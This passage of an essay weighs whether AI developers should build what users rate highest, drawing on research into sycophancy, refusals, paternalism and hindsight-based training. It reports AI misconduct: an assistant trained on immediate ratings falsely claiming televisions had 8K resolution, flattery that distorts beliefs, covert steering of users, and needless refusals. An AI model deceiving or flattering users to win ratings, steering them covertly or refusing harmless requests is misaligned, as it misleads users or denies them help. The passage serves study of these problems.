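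Legal pressure could also lead companies to refuse too often. People are more likely to sue over an answer that harmed someone than over an answer they never got, so a cautious company might refuse many harmless medical questions to avoid one dangerous reply. Those refusals would hurt users more than the company.

Some safeguards would be unpopular because they reduce privacy. A company could have staff read conversations that suggest a user is in danger, but Zou's respondents wanted to avoid human review more than any other feature. Their choices between hypothetical plans implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Yet many people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted a human to review the conversation when the person in crisis was a friend.

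## Whether developers should build what users prefer

A company that makes its assistant warmer or less cautious can tell critics that it is giving people what they want. OpenAI has made a commercial version of this argument, that developers with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. A related idea runs through technical research. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it "preferentist": to align an AI with a person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences. They reject this view, but it can be set out as an argument:

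1. People's ratings and choices show what they want.
2. Giving people what they want serves them.
3. Nobody else has interests at stake that outweigh theirs.
4. So developers should build the assistant that people rate highest and choose most.

All three premises are plausible when someone wants an email shortened. They are weaker for the corrections and refusals that users dislike.

### Whether ratings and choices show what people want

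The warehouse applicant's survey answer, rating, choice and later regret each indicated a different preference. A developer who wants to follow her preference therefore has to choose among the four, and the argument gives no reason to favour the ones that are easiest to collect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence of what people value, which a developer can misread. If most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but it doesn't reliably show whether they think, all things considered, that a model should copy authors' work. Hired raters also usually answer a narrow question, such as which reply follows the instructions better, rather than which assistant they would want in their lives.

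Assistants can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers can't treat preferences as a fixed target, because AI systems help to shape them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing users in ways they may not want. If a developer makes an assistant more flattering and then finds that its users like flattery, the assistant may have partly caused that preference.

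### Whether people benefit from getting what they want

Some users never notice that an assistant has harmed them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions and apparently acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users kept their beliefs and showed no regret. Such cases are rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. But these users' satisfaction can't show that the assistant served them well, because they don't know it harmed them.

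People's wishes also adapt to what is available, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued, so someone with few options may come to want little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what an AI should do for a person whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Nearly all current chatbots tend to side with the user, and people who have used no other kind may have learned to want that. No study seems to have tested this. The idea is also easy to abuse, because a critic could dismiss any preference they dislike as an adaptation.

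The main reply is that adults may choose comfort over criticism. *Antagonistic AI* (2024) objects to a "latent paternalism" in AI that assumes what is good for some is good for all, and argues that users should bear some of the responsibility. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training for user satisfaction may bias models towards agreement even when disagreement would serve people better. But Meng warns that reducing sycophancy "could also diminish the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Sharma and colleagues also allow that high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't consider deference harmful in itself.

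This reply works best when people know what they are choosing. If the applicant knows her letter has faults and asks for encouragement the night before her interview, an assistant that encourages her is serving her. But if she asks whether the letter is ready and mistakes praise for an honest verdict, she hasn't chosen comfort over criticism, because she doesn't know there was any criticism to hear. Many users who seem to choose comfort are probably making the same mistake, since people in the quarrel experiments thought the flattering assistant was as objective as the critical one.

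When an AI outperforms its users, the possible harm is that they lose a skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that test, a job applicant loses little if she never learns to format a CV, but she may lose more if she always lets an assistant decide how to describe her.

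### Whether anyone else has more at stake

Refusals mostly protect people outside the conversation. If the assistant adds a false forklift licence to a job applicant's CV, it puts her future colleagues at risk, and they don't get to rate the reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal assistant that promotes its user's interests within limits and might refuse a request to directly harm someone else.

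A simple calculation shows what users' votes leave out. Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Answering one of them does harm H, and answering an honest user brings a benefit B. Leaving everything else aside, refusing is better when:

pH > (1 − p)B

If H is 1,000 times as large as B, refusing is better once more than one requester in 1,001 intends harm. Votes help a developer estimate B but contain almost no information about p or H, so even a unanimous vote against refusals couldn't settle whether to refuse.

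However, H is often close to zero, either because the request is harmless, as many of the refused prompts in Pasch's data seem to have been, or because the same information is easy to find online. *Antagonistic AI* adds that corporate models steer people towards "ethically preferable" choices partly to shield the company from criticism. Askell and Carlsmith share some of this worry in *Claude's Constitution*, where they warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. When a refusal protects nobody, the user's displeasure is the main remaining consideration, so the argument from preference succeeds.

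An assistant that agrees with its user can also harm other people, such as someone the user has quarrelled with. Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering assistant made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel.

### Overriding preferences for the user's own good

Perhaps developers should decide for users when users can't see a harm, since a developer can look for patterns across millions of conversations while a user sees only their own. Askell and Carlsmith hold a limited version of this view. They want Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for users' "deep interests and intentions" and not just to please them, but they also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. In a passage that Simanaitis quotes, Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce the harm from sycophancy and call for outside pressure through "accountability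 frameworks".

An assistant can correct people without overriding their preferences. According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), help can become unjustified paternalism when it restricts the choices of someone acting on well-informed and considered values rather than in ignorance. An assistant that points out wrong dates in an applicant's letter informs her and leaves her free to send it anyway. If it refused to write a blunt but honest letter because a softer one would be better for her, it would restrict her choice. Developers can therefore defend most corrections without claiming to know what is good for people.

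Their case is weaker when nobody can say who is right. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, on subjects from student debt to software design, and made each model pick a side. In fresh conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies.

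Across all topics, 46 per cent of replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position when the model had picked the opposite side, compared with 16 per cent when it had picked the same side. The model did not disclose its own view in 85 per cent of the critical replies. The study shows that people get different guidance depending on whose model they use, usually without knowing it. AI judges scored the replies and no real users took part, so the study doesn't show whether the steering changed anyone's mind. Pradhan and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic paternalism" for a system that substitutes its judgement for the user's on questions with no right answer.

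Developers would also need to know how much agreement is too much. Meng's letter questions Cheng and colleagues' human baseline, because highly rated online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary conversation, in which people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the AI's social role. People expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and often use one AI as all three. The researchers compared AI with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, and got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. A developer can therefore establish that its assistant takes the user's side more than strangers do, but the researchers leave open how close friends would compare.

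Needless refusals are another reason for caution about overruling users, because they show that developers who already do so often misjudge the risk. A developer that overruled people for their own good would have even less evidence to check its judgment against, since no third party could complain of being harmed.

### Letting users set how much an assistant challenges them

One compromise is to let users choose how much criticism they get. OpenAI invests in personalisation because it doubts that any single set of behaviours will suit everyone. Existing personality settings mainly change an assistant's tone, but a similar setting could control how often it looks for flaws or argues the other side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe one way to build this, with separate models of what people want in different contexts and a mode that the user selects.

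Current models seem capable of arguing either side of a question. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to make the best case for a given side, all six did so at nearly full strength, whichever side they had picked themselves.

The best evidence that people would benefit from AI built around their ideal preferences comes from recommendation systems. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 6,488 people, using algorithms that based recommendations on either what each person actually preferred or what they would ideally prefer. People clicked somewhat less on the ideal recommendations, but felt better off and more often thought their time was well spent. An assistant could likewise ask people how much criticism they would ideally want, instead of inferring it from their thumbs-up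 ratings. But few people take a recommendation personally, so the result may not carry over to criticism of their work.

No published study seems to have let people set how much an assistant challenges them and then followed the results. People who most need a challenge might turn it off, and many would probably never open the settings, which would leave the decision with whoever chose the default. OpenAI calls defaults "powerful". A user's preferences can also change, and developers would have to decide which to follow. The applicant might ask for tough criticism on Sunday and switch it off an hour before Monday's deadline. A setting that took a day to change would hold her to her calmer choice but override what she wanted on Monday.

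### Training on judgements made after the outcome

Developers could also keep following users' judgements but collect them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates a conversation as it ends is partly predicting how things will turn out. The assistant can influence that prediction, so training rewards it for raising false hopes. Their method simulates what the user would do next and what would follow, then shows the evaluator the outcome before asking for a rating.

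They tested this with a shopping assistant that knew each product's features, which the customer had to ask about. A model trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer the truth. During training, a larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings. Then 200 people tried the finished assistants. Each person had a requirement to meet, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

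| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. People liked the two assistants about equally before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those early ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

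Ordinary reward models may not solve this problem on their own. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each prompt did not substantially change the share that supported disempowerment.

Shopping is an easy case for hindsight, however, because customers find out at once whether a product has a feature. Nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. The users who adopted false beliefs would presumably still approve of their conversations a month later. A simulated outcome could expose harms that real users never discover, but only if the simulator has the correct facts.

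The assistant can also influence users' later judgements. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers asking users to judge afterwards how well a model respected their preferences, but notes that the model may have changed those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for such change, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious.

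### Public rules for refusals

Neither a personal setting nor a user's later judgement can settle how much risk other people should bear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone affected by AI systems should help negotiate the standards for them. They see no great loss if people disagree and each use an AI that suits them, provided it has little effect on others. On this view, the applicant could choose how gently an assistant criticises her letter, but not whether it helps her fake a licence.

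Published rules also make refusals easier to contest. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* points out that such rules let people see whether the company intended a reply and whether it followed its own policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also wants to give people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Askell and Carlsmith warn that rules can't anticipate every situation, and favour them mainly where mistakes would be severe. Their reasoning supports rules for requests about weapons more than for awkward medical questions.

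Some evidence suggests that developers can draw such rules from public opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for incorporating public input when training a language model. OpenAI turned the rankings from its survey of about 1,000 people into proposed changes to its Model Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and concedes that a partly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

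A survey of the general public may also give too little weight to the people a refusal protects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority, or in some cases a veto, to those most directly affected by a harm. For forged forklift licences, that would mean giving more weight to the views of warehouse workers than to those of job applicants.

No study seems to have tested whether people resent a refusal less when they can look up the rule behind it. Onlookers liked robots that cited rules when refusing requests, but these onlookers had not made the requests themselves.
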